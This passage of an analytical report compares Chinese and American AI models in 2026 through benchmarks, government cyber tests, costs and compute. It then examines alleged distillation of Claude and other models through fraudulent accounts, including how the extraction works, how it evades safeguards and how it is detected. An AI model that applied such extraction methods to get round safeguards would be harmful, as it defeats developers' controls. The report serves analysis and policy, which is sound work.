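| Since Epoch's trend line passed K3's score (about 10 February 2026) | 5.1 months |

The choice of method changes the estimated gap by only a month. Uncertainty about K3's score has a larger effect. Comparing the two ends of the score's 90% interval with the same trend line gives a gap of 3 to 7 months.

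Private tests can show a larger gap. Z.ai placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make it two months behind at most. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing office, tried the model on unpublished programming tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly weaker on them than Opus 4.6, a model more than four months older. This suggests that GLM-5.2 is more than four months behind in programming, but not how much more.

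Release dates also don't account for how long labs hold finished models before releasing them. If American labs held their models for three months and Moonshot held K3 for one, K3's true delay would be two months longer, or about 6.4 months counting from GPT-5.4 Pro. If an American lab had an unreleased model five points above Fable 5, the gap would be 10 points, or 8.6 months at Epoch's rate. Both cases are hypothetical, but they show why anyone describing the frontier should say whether they include unreleased models.

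Epoch AI found that Chinese models were an average of seven months behind American ones between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in those years came from the United States. For early 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models an average of four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones. Dividing 8 points by the yearly rate of improvement, however, gives a delay of nearly seven months, so Epoch's figures can support either a smaller or a larger estimate of the gap.

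None of this predicts when China will catch up. If both sides improve at the same rate, a four-month delay stays a four-month delay.

### The US government's tests

CAISI is in the same department as the office that writes the export controls, so it isn't a neutral evaluator, but it does explain its methods. For GLM-5.2, it ran the published weights on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's own results to check its setup. It turned off the American models' outer safety filters for the capability tests so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores.

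Its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, found the models behind American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption, according to CAISI. In November 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. The July 2026 assessment gives scores for GLM-5.2 and for DeepSeek V4 Pro in its original April version (all in per cent):

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
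|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language (unpublished) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing reported software faults | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| ExploitBench: attacking a browser engine through known flaws | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| FrontierScience: olympiad science problems | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
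| OTIS AIME 2025: school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

The last two rows are close to useless for measuring the gap, since every model gets almost everything right. Across all its tests, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. Measured by release dates, the ECI puts GLM-5.2 about seven months behind. The two organisations used different tests and got nearly the same answer, which is decent evidence that neither is far off.

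CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 more narrowly, on its ability to carry out cyberattacks. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program on the target, in any of 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved it in 20.

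The two institutes also tested models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5, TechInformed reports. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so K3 did less than half of the work. The institutes still judged that K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself once someone had directed it to and given it initial access.

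K3's deficit on this test looks much larger than five ECI points would suggest. Cyberattack is only one skill, so the test doesn't measure the overall gap, but officials worried about security have good reason to look at it before a general index.

### Public benchmarks and unseen work

American critics often say that Chinese models do better on public benchmarks than in real use, and some of the evidence supports them. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Scientific American. But on the ECI, K3 scores slightly below both, by 1.3 and 0.4 points, though these differences are well within the margin of error.

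How much further GLM-5.2 falls behind on CAISI's unpublished PortBench than on a public test depends on which American model it is compared with. It is 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 36 behind on PortBench, which seems to be stronger evidence for the critics. But scores near the top of a test bunch together, as the ECI example showed, so it is fairer to compare odds (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing). GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and 5 times on the private one, as the critics would expect, while Opus 4.8's odds are 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both. The two tests also involve different kinds of programming, which may affect the gaps.

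DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash narrowly beat GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public test, according to *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (Peng, 2026). But it trailed two American models on Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of a tax professional's work that counts an attempt as a pass only if it meets 95% of a detailed marking scheme. V4.1-Flash passed 1.2% of the time, compared with 10.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 4.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Two other Chinese models, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, never passed.

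Such a strict pass mark exaggerates the differences between models, since a model that gets 90% of every tax return right scores zero. Some non-Chinese models also did badly, with Google's small Gemini 3.8 Flash scoring 0.8% and the French model Mistral Large 4 scoring zero. Still, no Chinese model scored close to the leading American ones.

According to Aigazine, Chinese open-weight models were about seven months behind American models in early 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the gap was wider on harder problems.

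Chinese models lose ground on long, hard or unfamiliar tasks, as critics say, but these tests don't show why. The developers may have tuned their models to public benchmarks, or the models may be weaker in ways that easy tests can't reveal. To find out, someone would have to write public and private tests of the same kind and difficulty and give both to the same models.

### Cost per completed task

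Developers advertise a price per token, but customers want finished work:

cost per completed task = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

A model that costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time costs $2 per finished task. One that costs $1.50 per attempt and succeeds nine times out of ten costs $1.67 per finished task and leaves fewer failures to find and fix.

A low token price can also be misleading, because the model may use a lot of tokens. MiniMax charges $3.10 per million output tokens for M4, against a median of $10 for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4*. But M4 used 143 million output tokens to complete Artificial Analysis' index, about twice the median, and averaged $1.74 and 16.9 minutes per task. 有机大橘子, who tried M4 for two days, liked its price and its designs but found that even a simple web page often took ten minutes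 or more.

The American model GPT-6 Astra, set to its lowest reasoning effort, scored slightly higher than Kimi K3 at full effort for less than half the cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Kimi K3*. Astra scored 46 on the index at $0.82 per task, while K3 scored 44 at $2.00. At full effort, Astra scored 53 at $3.26 per task.

DeepSeek's models are cheap to use, unlike K3 at full effort. 凤凰网's *中国AI闪电战* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek's V4 Flash completed a workload for $0.03 that cost $3.15 with Claude Fable 5. Even if V4 Flash succeeded only a tenth as often as Fable 5, each success would cost about a tenth as much.

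These are all prices, which may differ from what it costs developers to provide the service. A developer may be selling at a loss to win users, or at a comfortable margin because customers will pay it.

### Computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For three 2025 models, Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2 Thinking and, more speculatively, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4.

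If the estimates are right, Grok 4 took about 120 times as much computation to train as Kimi K2 Thinking, yet the two are less than one point apart on the ECI. K2 Thinking came out four months later and could draw on newer methods, and perhaps on the outputs of stronger models, which the next section discusses. Training compute is a poor guide to how good a model is. The training compute figures also leave out the experiments and failed runs that come before the final one.

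According to 有机大橘子, most of the Claude models that Anthropic trained in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations each, under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. Labs are also moving computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. For M4, MiniMax used a fifth as much computation on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, and it plans to raise that to half. It reported no sign yet that the benefits were running out, so a shortage of chips will probably hold Chinese developers back more as the method spreads.

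### Chips, deployment and industrial use

The gap in chips is much wider than the gap in models. Huawei's 950DT has 13% of the computing power of Nvidia's GB300 and half its memory, according to MiniMax figures that Paul reports. But MiniMax says that M4 on the Huawei chip produces three times as much text as Kimi K3.1 does on the Nvidia chip, at the same speed for each user. This compares different models as well as different chips, so it mostly shows how much it helps to design a model around weak hardware. M4 uses only 66 billion of its 2.74 trillion parameters for each token, and it keeps much of its working memory on ordinary storage drives.

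Rhodium Group estimates that total American spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 is nearly six times China's. Spending is a rough measure of computing power, because chips and buildings cost different amounts in the two countries.

A shortage of chips shows first in deployment. When Moonshot ran out of capacity for K3, it turned people away, and the five-point gap to Fable 5 made no difference to them. Publishing the weights eases that shortage, because other companies can then run the model on their own chips.

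Industrial use is harder to measure, and a country that leads in models may not lead in industrial use. The Stanford index lists 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China, but it shows China ahead in robots, according to Caixin Global. It also puts robots' success rate on real-world tasks at 12%, so China's lead in robots owes little to the kind of general ability that the ECI measures.

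## How much Chinese models owe to distillation

A developer that trails by four to seven months can learn from the models ahead of it because they are already on sale. Chinese developers have done this with American models, and some of their researchers have published papers about it. The evidence that they copied is much stronger than the evidence of how much it helped, which nobody outside the companies has measured.

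### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants its model to repair faulty computer programs. It starts by collecting questions, which here are programs with known faults. These should cover many programming languages and kinds of error, because a student model improves most on tasks similar to its examples. The developer can take the programs from public software collections, write them itself or have the teacher model generate them.

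It then sends the questions to the teacher and saves the replies. With the teacher's weights, it could also record the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next word, which is much more information than the one word the teacher produced. API customers usually get only the text.

The most useful text for distillation is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. When a model fixes a bug in code, for example, the fix may be a single changed line, but the reasoning goes through the likely causes and rules them out one by one. A student model trained on that reasoning can learn a method for finding bugs. American labs therefore hide most of the reasoning, and Claude gives customers only a summary. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers who want its answers have to disguise who they are.

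Teacher models make mistakes, so the developer filters their replies. It might request four repairs for each of 10,000 programs and test every repair by running the program. If 24,000 of the 40,000 repairs work, it might keep 9,000 after removing near-duplicates and answers with muddled reasoning. For tasks that no program can check, such as writing a legal summary, a person or a model has to judge the answers.

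Fine-tuning then trains the student on the examples that remain. It uses the same measure of error as pretraining. For a question *x* and a teacher's answer made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Each *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the question and the answer so far. For a two-token answer, a student that gives each token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1.39. Raising both probabilities to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.21. After training on enough examples, the student writes similar working for programs it has never seen.

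The teacher can also grade the student's own repairs, and the grades serve as the reward for reinforcement learning. The student can then find solutions the teacher would not have written, because it isn't imitating the teacher's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader in this way.

DeepSeek showed how well distillation can work when it published R1 in January 2025. It fine-tuned six small models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions to reasoning problems. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on a school mathematics competition, close to R1's own 79.8%. The same starting model scored 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead, without a teacher.

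Distillation works well for skills with a recognisable procedure, including mathematics, coding and using software tools. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's experiments produced significant gains in such skills with fewer exchanges than Chinese developers had collected, but it doesn't give their size. Anthropic also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology work or cyberattacks even when the training examples contain little about either.

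Facts transfer less well, because the student model learns only those that appear in the teacher's answers. Anthropic says Claude's safeguards don't transfer. Distillation also can't supply the pretrained model the developer starts from, or the chips and engineering needed to train a very large one.

### What the American labs allege

OpenAI has complained about Chinese distillation since early 2025. In a February 2026 letter to Congress, it accused Chinese actors of trying to recreate its whole training process, according to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. Google published its own evidence that month.

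Anthropic has given the most detailed numbers. In February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its reply) with Claude. In June it put Alibaba's total at 28.8 million exchanges. Its September report covered seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five of them, including the phone maker Xiaomi.

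| Developer | Exchanges, February disclosure | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | not accused | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
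| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | – |

Moonshot's September total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but it covers a much longer period. It averages about 250,000 exchanges a day, compared with about 860,000 for DeepSeek.

Many of these exchanges also never became training examples. Anthropic says Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, presented the replies as Kimi's, and saved at least some of them for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba's staff used Claude for help with building training infrastructure and researching model designs, which benefited the company but isn't distillation.

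Anthropic identified the developers in its February disclosure from network addresses, account data and information from other companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. These links would be strong evidence if outsiders could check them, but neither disclosure includes the underlying records. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

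### What the US government alleges

The joint advisory of 8 September, numbered AA26-251A, names fewer Chinese companies than Anthropic's September report but covers more American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists its main findings:

- DeepSeek has run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024.
- Moonshot has taken millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT since mid-2025.
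- Alibaba distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen.
- MiniMax extracted reasoning and data for reinforcement learning.
- StepFun extracted reasoning and coding skills in late 2025 and early 2026.
- Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

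The advisory would be valuable confirmation if the agencies made their own observations, but if they worked mainly from the labs' records, it adds official backing to the same evidence.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable

Kratsios made the narrower claim in July that Moonshot built Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Fable 5 came out only five weeks before K3. Pretraining a 2.8-trillion-parameter model almost certainly takes longer than that, so Fable could have contributed only to K3's post-training.

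Five weeks is long enough for that. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

But Anthropic's September report offers little support for the claim about Fable. In the ten-day episode it describes, the vast majority of Moonshot's requests went to Opus, an older line of Claude models. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and that it was Z.ai, not Moonshot, that tried to copy Fable and gave up because of the safeguards. Kratsios may have evidence that Anthropic left out, but the public evidence supports only the weaker claim that Moonshot trained on Claude.

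The AI blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks Moonshot distilled Claude and probably relied largely on Fable, but considers this "nothing close to the whole story". K3 is much bigger than its predecessors, and thezvi thinks its practical performance is roughly as expected for its size. An early estimate also put K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, so it needs no special explanation.

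Moonshot was doing well before Fable existed. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and then K2.6 led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index. Moonshot may still have copied earlier Claude models, which the US agencies say it had been doing since mid-2025.

### Evidence from outside the labs

In an investigation carried by AsiaOne, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is attractive because a Chinese team can pay for one expensive answer from an American model and reuse it many times.

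Several of the papers describe distillation openly. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them.

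These papers are good evidence that Chinese researchers, including some at Alibaba, trained models on the outputs of American models. They are much weaker evidence about the companies' best models. A university's improvements to an existing Qwen model don't show how Alibaba made it, and Alibaba's paper covers smaller models and a limited set of languages.

Chinese models have also sometimes called themselves Claude. China-US Focus' *The Identity Crisis* (2026) discusses an earlier Kimi model that did so, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has posted about Kimi K3's identity. Such claims are weak evidence of distillation, because the web contains a lot of chatbot-written text, including introductions like "I'm Claude". A model can learn from this text in pretraining without its developer using Claude. A developer that did distil Claude could also delete every mention of the name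 from its training examples.

The Stack's *Stolen valor* reports on a paper in which eight researchers from seven institutions suggest that Moonshot may have found a way to obtain reasoning that American labs conceal. The paper also implicates Z.ai's GLM-5.2. These claims are closer to the labs' accusations than a model misidentifying itself is, and they come from researchers outside the labs.

Developers who train on another model's outputs can remove its name from the data more easily than its habits. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Several of the researchers work at the University of Science and Technology of China, so they have no obvious reason to favour the American account.

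The researchers tried to separate the models' habits from the steps a task requires. For example, every model that cancels a flight has to use the cancellation tool, so the researchers ignored that step. Some models also look up the reservation first to double-check it. Two models count as agreeing if they both take this optional step or both skip it. The researchers combined the rate of agreement with two measures of how models order their steps and reuse results. They also had another AI model rate, from 1 to 5, how similarly the models worded their replies.

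| Model | Similarity of actions to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) | Similarity of wording (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 83.0 | 3.85 |
| Kimi K2, thinking version | 82.7 | 3.65 |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.3 | 3.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5 | 3.15 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.6 | 3.05 |
| Kimi K2, standard version | 77.9 | 3.46 |
| GPT-5 | 76.1 | 2.70 |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.9 | 2.40 |

The thinking version of Kimi K2 acted almost as much like Sonnet 4.5 as Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 did. But GPT-4.1 was only about three points behind Kimi, and it came out months before Sonnet 4.5, so OpenAI can't have trained it on Sonnet's answers. Models evidently develop similar habits for other reasons too. Kimi stands out more clearly in its wording.

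The researchers tested their method by distilling a model. Its actions became more like its teacher's and less like those of an unrelated model, while older measures of similarity rose for both. So the method can detect a particular teacher's influence, at least when the researchers know which model is the teacher.

Text from the web doesn't explain the pattern very well. The developers of Qwen and Kimi can collect the same public pages, so web text should have made their models similarly Claude-like. The two versions of Kimi K2 also presumably share their pretraining, yet the thinking version acts more like Claude, which suggests that the difference comes from post-training. That version may have been trained on Claude's answers, or it may act more like Claude because it reasons before acting, as the version of Sonnet in the comparison does. DeepSeek V3.1 also acted more like Sonnet when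 it reasoned first, but its wording became less similar, while Kimi's became more similar.

On balance, the study makes it more likely that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on Claude's outputs, either directly or through data from someone else who had done so. It provides little evidence that Alibaba did the same with Qwen3. But Anthropic's largest allegation concerns later Qwen models, and developers may learn to hide traces of distillation. Jamestown describes a 2025 paper in which other researchers at the same university looked for ways to make distillation harder to detect.

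### How much text is 151 million exchanges?

Comparing Anthropic's count of exchanges with a training run requires converting exchanges to tokens. We assume 5,000 tokens per exchange, including the request and any reasoning. This is a guess, but it is consistent with the advisory, which, according to MeriTalk, refers to billions of tokens across millions of interactions. We also assume that pretraining uses 15 trillion tokens, about what DeepSeek and Moonshot reported for their V3 and K2 models.

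| Anthropic's claim | Tokens at 5,000 per exchange | Share of 15 trillion pretraining tokens | Exchanges ÷ 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February: 150,000 | 0.75 billion | 0.005% | 0.2 |
| Moonshot, February: 3.4 million | 17 billion | 0.1% | 4 |
| MiniMax, February: 13 million | 65 billion | 0.4% | 16 |
| Moonshot, September: 23 million | 115 billion | 0.8% | 29 |
| Alibaba, September: 151 million | 755 billion | 5% | 189 |

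How large the copying looks depends on the comparison. Even Alibaba's exchanges come to a twentieth of a pretraining run, but Alibaba collected 189 times as many exchanges as the number of examples DeepSeek used to transform its small models.

The comparison with the 800,000 examples is more relevant, because developers mostly use a teacher's answers in post-training, where a small amount of good data can improve a model a lot. But it is a poor guide to how much Alibaba gained. A large model close to the frontier gains less from its teacher than DeepSeek's small students gained from R1. DeepSeek had also filtered its 800,000 examples, while Anthropic counts raw exchanges, including those that a developer threw away or used for something else.

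The estimates also depend on the assumed length of each exchange. When a model works on a long programming task, each new request may resend everything that came before, so one exchange can run to 50,000 tokens, most of which the developer already has. Using 50,000 in the table would raise Alibaba's figure from 5% to 50%, even though Qwen would have no additional material to learn from.

The cost of the answers is no better as a measure. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, 0.75 billion tokens would cost $11,250. The US advisory's objection to DeepSeek's widely cited $5.6 million training cost is that it excludes data acquired through distillation, according to The Next Web. Adding the price of that data might hardly change the figure. Distillation saved DeepSeek the expense of the experts and experiments it would otherwise have needed to produce equally good examples. The $5.6 million also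 excluded DeepSeek's earlier research, as the company stated at the time.

To measure the gain from distillation properly, someone would have to train the same model twice, once on answers from American models and once on the best substitute the developer could have made itself. The Chinese companies could do this, but none is known to have published such a comparison for a flagship model.

### The main reason, or one factor?

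Reuters' sources disagreed about whether distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have, as Washington believes, or just one factor. "One factor" is easier to defend because it could mean 5% of the progress or 45%. "The main reason" ought to mean that most of the progress would not have happened without distillation.

Anthropic, which has seen more of the evidence than almost anyone, made a weaker claim in February. It wrote that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but it did not call distillation the main cause. It had a reason to emphasise distillation, because it was defending export controls against the view that Chinese progress shows they have failed.

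The timing doesn't fit Washington's view well, and it counts against distillation as the main reason Chinese models narrowed the gap. On the Epoch index, the gap shrank sharply between September 2023 and January 2025, but the agencies date the campaigns only from late 2024, after most of the catching up. The gap then grew for more than a year while the alleged copying continued. Chinese developers may have distilled American models earlier without anyone noticing, and the gap might have grown faster without the copying.

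The autumn of 2026 was a rough test of how much Chinese models depend on distillation, because OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to distil. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), a Reuters story, reports that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One person familiar with the matter said the stronger safeguards were partly to blame. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises the same Reuters story, reports that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot's work, according to a person familiar with the company. The person said Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

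If these accounts are right, distillation was still useful enough in late 2026 for its loss to cause delays. But too much else changed at the same time to say how large the effect was:

- The US rule on renting advanced chips abroad took effect on 19 November. It came too late to explain much of a missed November target, but it could push GLM-5.5 into 2027, one of the sources said.
- GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Z.ai's stopgap release, GLM-5.4. Larger models are harder to train, and developers miss deadlines for ordinary reasons.
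- Moonshot found other teachers. Its progress in late 2026 therefore shows what happens when a developer loses its preferred sources, and it might slow down much more without any.
- The sources are anonymous, and people close to a company that is behind schedule may prefer to blame American restrictions.

Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. None of Reuters' sources estimated the delay from safeguards. The shortage of computing power looks like the bigger threat, at least for Moonshot.

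The two companies' next models may offer a better test. Moonshot rents its training computers abroad, while Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. Both companies should slow down if safeguards are the main obstacle, but Moonshot should slow down more than Z.ai if the main obstacle is chips.

Even a clean test would miss the gains Chinese developers have already made. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that distilling each generation of American models lets them "lock in gains". A model keeps what it has learned when its developer loses access to the teacher, and the developer can use it to teach the next model. CNAS notes that MiniMax claims its M2.7 model helped in its own training. Kratsios's prediction that such models will lose their abilities as detection improves is therefore too strong. They could still fall behind if American models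 improve and Chinese developers can't distil the new ones.

Distillation probably gave several Chinese developers substantial help with coding, tool use and reasoning, and saved them time and money. There is no good evidence that it produced most of their progress, and the timing of the gap between US and Chinese models counts against that. A developer's own tests could show that distillation helped more or less than this.

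### Copying to catch up or to do harm

According to Anthropic, the Chinese companies concentrated on copying coding, reasoning and tool use, which are skills that customers pay for and that a developer trying to catch up would want. MiniMax's quick move to a newer Claude model also makes sense if it wanted to train its next product on output from the best model available.

Other alleged conduct is worse than copying but still has a commercial explanation. If Moonshot presented Claude's answers to its customers as Kimi's, it deceived them and exposed their data, but it also gained better answers and new training material. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude write acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own model to avoid censored topics. A company that has to satisfy Chinese regulators would want such examples whatever it thought of Anthropic.

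The government's part in the alleged campaigns doesn't establish their motive. The advisory's phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" could be true even if officials only watched companies compete. The Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, which is a reason to want good models in China.

Evidence of intent to weaken American labs might include a message in which a company's managers discuss cutting Anthropic's revenue, or a costly campaign that did not improve the company's own models. Neither the labs' disclosures nor the published accounts of the advisory describe any such evidence.

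The claim that Chinese developers depend on American models is also hard to reconcile with the claim that they want to ruin the companies that make them. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that developers who rely too much on distillation could end up waiting for others' breakthroughs. If Moonshot needs Claude to make progress, it would be held back if Anthropic could no longer afford to train new models. It would benefit from Anthropic's failure only if it could manage without Claude, in which case distillation can't be central to how it builds models.

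## Why Chinese companies release their model weights

Training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 costs around $200 million, according to an estimate that Kotasthane and colleagues cite. Chinese companies have several possible reasons to give away such an expensive product, which differ by company.

### Low costs and shared progress

Chinese companies may release their model weights partly because they have less money at stake. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that training R1 cost $294,000, although that excludes the far higher cost of V3, the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek's models cost less to train because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and distillation reduces the cost of post-training. Kai-Fu Lee says Chinese companies spend less than a tenth of what the top American companies spend on training, and get models that are 90% to 95% as capable.

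Publishing weights also spares companies from repeating one another's work. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, gives an example from late 2025. The most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, was then a small video-captioning model that ByteDance had built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models instead of starting from scratch.

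But a company would save just as much by using its rivals' weights and keeping its own private. Low costs make giving a model away affordable but not profitable, so the companies must expect something else in return.

### Reputation and prestige

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave his reasons in a 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing to it earned the company respect. He also said that "moats created by closed source are temporary" and that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up.

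Founders usually describe their motives flatteringly, but Liang said this when few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the company apparently succeeded with little or no direct state support. China's premier, Li Qiang, invited Liang to a high-level symposium only after the V3 model had drawn wide attention.

Respect can help a start-up hire staff and raise money. Luong points to MiniMax, whose shares doubled on their first day of trading in Hong Kong in January 2026, as a sign that investors believe in open models. But MiniMax also sold consumer apps, which may have appealed to those investors just as much.

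DeepSeek's success also put pressure on its competitors, because a closed model is hard to sell when several free ones are about as good. The chief executive of Baidu, the Chinese search company, had been one of the country's most vocal advocates of closed models, but in June 2025 Baidu published the weights of Ernie 4.5.

The Chinese state gains prestige too. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping announced a 29-country AI cooperation body and pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries. Open models give those countries an alternative to American suppliers. Beijing already favoured openness in general before DeepSeek's R1 showed what it could do for China abroad. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces Xi's wording to the 2017 national AI plan, whose drafters were thinking of shared software and research and could not have foreseen today's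 language models.

### Turning a rival's product into a commodity

A commodity is a product that buyers treat as the same whoever sells it, like copper or wheat, so no seller can charge much more than its competitors. A company commoditises a rival's product by making a close substitute so cheap and easy to get that the rival can no longer set its own price.

Suppose an American lab sells 10 trillion tokens a month from a closed model, charging $10 per million tokens and spending $2 per million to run the model. The lab takes in $100 million a month and has $80 million left after running costs. It spends $60 million of that on research for its next model.

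A Chinese company then publishes the weights of a slightly weaker model, which is good enough for 70% of what the lab's customers do. Twenty hosting companies download it. They also pay $2 per million tokens to run it, and they undercut one another until the price is $2.50. The lab can respond in several ways:

| The lab's response | Left after running costs, per month |
|---|---|
| Keep charging $10 and lose the routine work | $24 million |
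| Charge $2.50 for everything | $5 million |
| Charge $2.50 for routine work and $10 for hard work | $27.5 million |

None of these pays for $60 million of research. Most of the money the lab has lost stays with customers, who now pay less, instead of going to the Chinese developer. The developer profits only if it also sells a complement, meaning something people buy more of when models are cheap, such as cloud computing, chips or robots.

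The result changes if lower prices attract more use. If routine work grew tenfold at $2.50, the lab would have $59 million left under split pricing, almost enough to pay for its research. It would do better still if it could run its models more cheaply than the hosts run theirs.

Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* makes both of these arguments in defence of the American labs. It predicts that revenue from running models will grow much faster than training costs, and it argues that OpenAI and Anthropic probably have among the lowest costs per correct answer. It also argues that the labs can charge high prices for now because they don't have enough chips to meet demand.

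Kimi K3 differed from the free model in the example. When Moonshot released the weights, Willison (2026) found seven providers already offering K3 on OpenRouter. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. K3 is expensive to run, and its licence requires large hosts to negotiate with Moonshot, which may explain why there was no price war.

In March 2024, before Kimi had open weights, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said closed models would end up better because they attract talent and capital. He said publishing a leading model "would very likely be irrational", but laggards might do it "to stir things up", since a weaker model had no value if its owner kept it closed.

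In August 2025, after releasing Kimi K2's weights, Yang said the decision was based on both technical belief and market strategy. Yang said that releasing the weights did not improve the base model but helped to find customers. For example, a start-up that wanted a legal assistant could train K2 further with its own tools.

These statements are consistent if Moonshot saw itself as a laggard. "Stir things up" is the closest any founder quoted here comes to expressing a hostile motive, but a challenger in any industry might say the same.

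### Cheap capital and too many competitors

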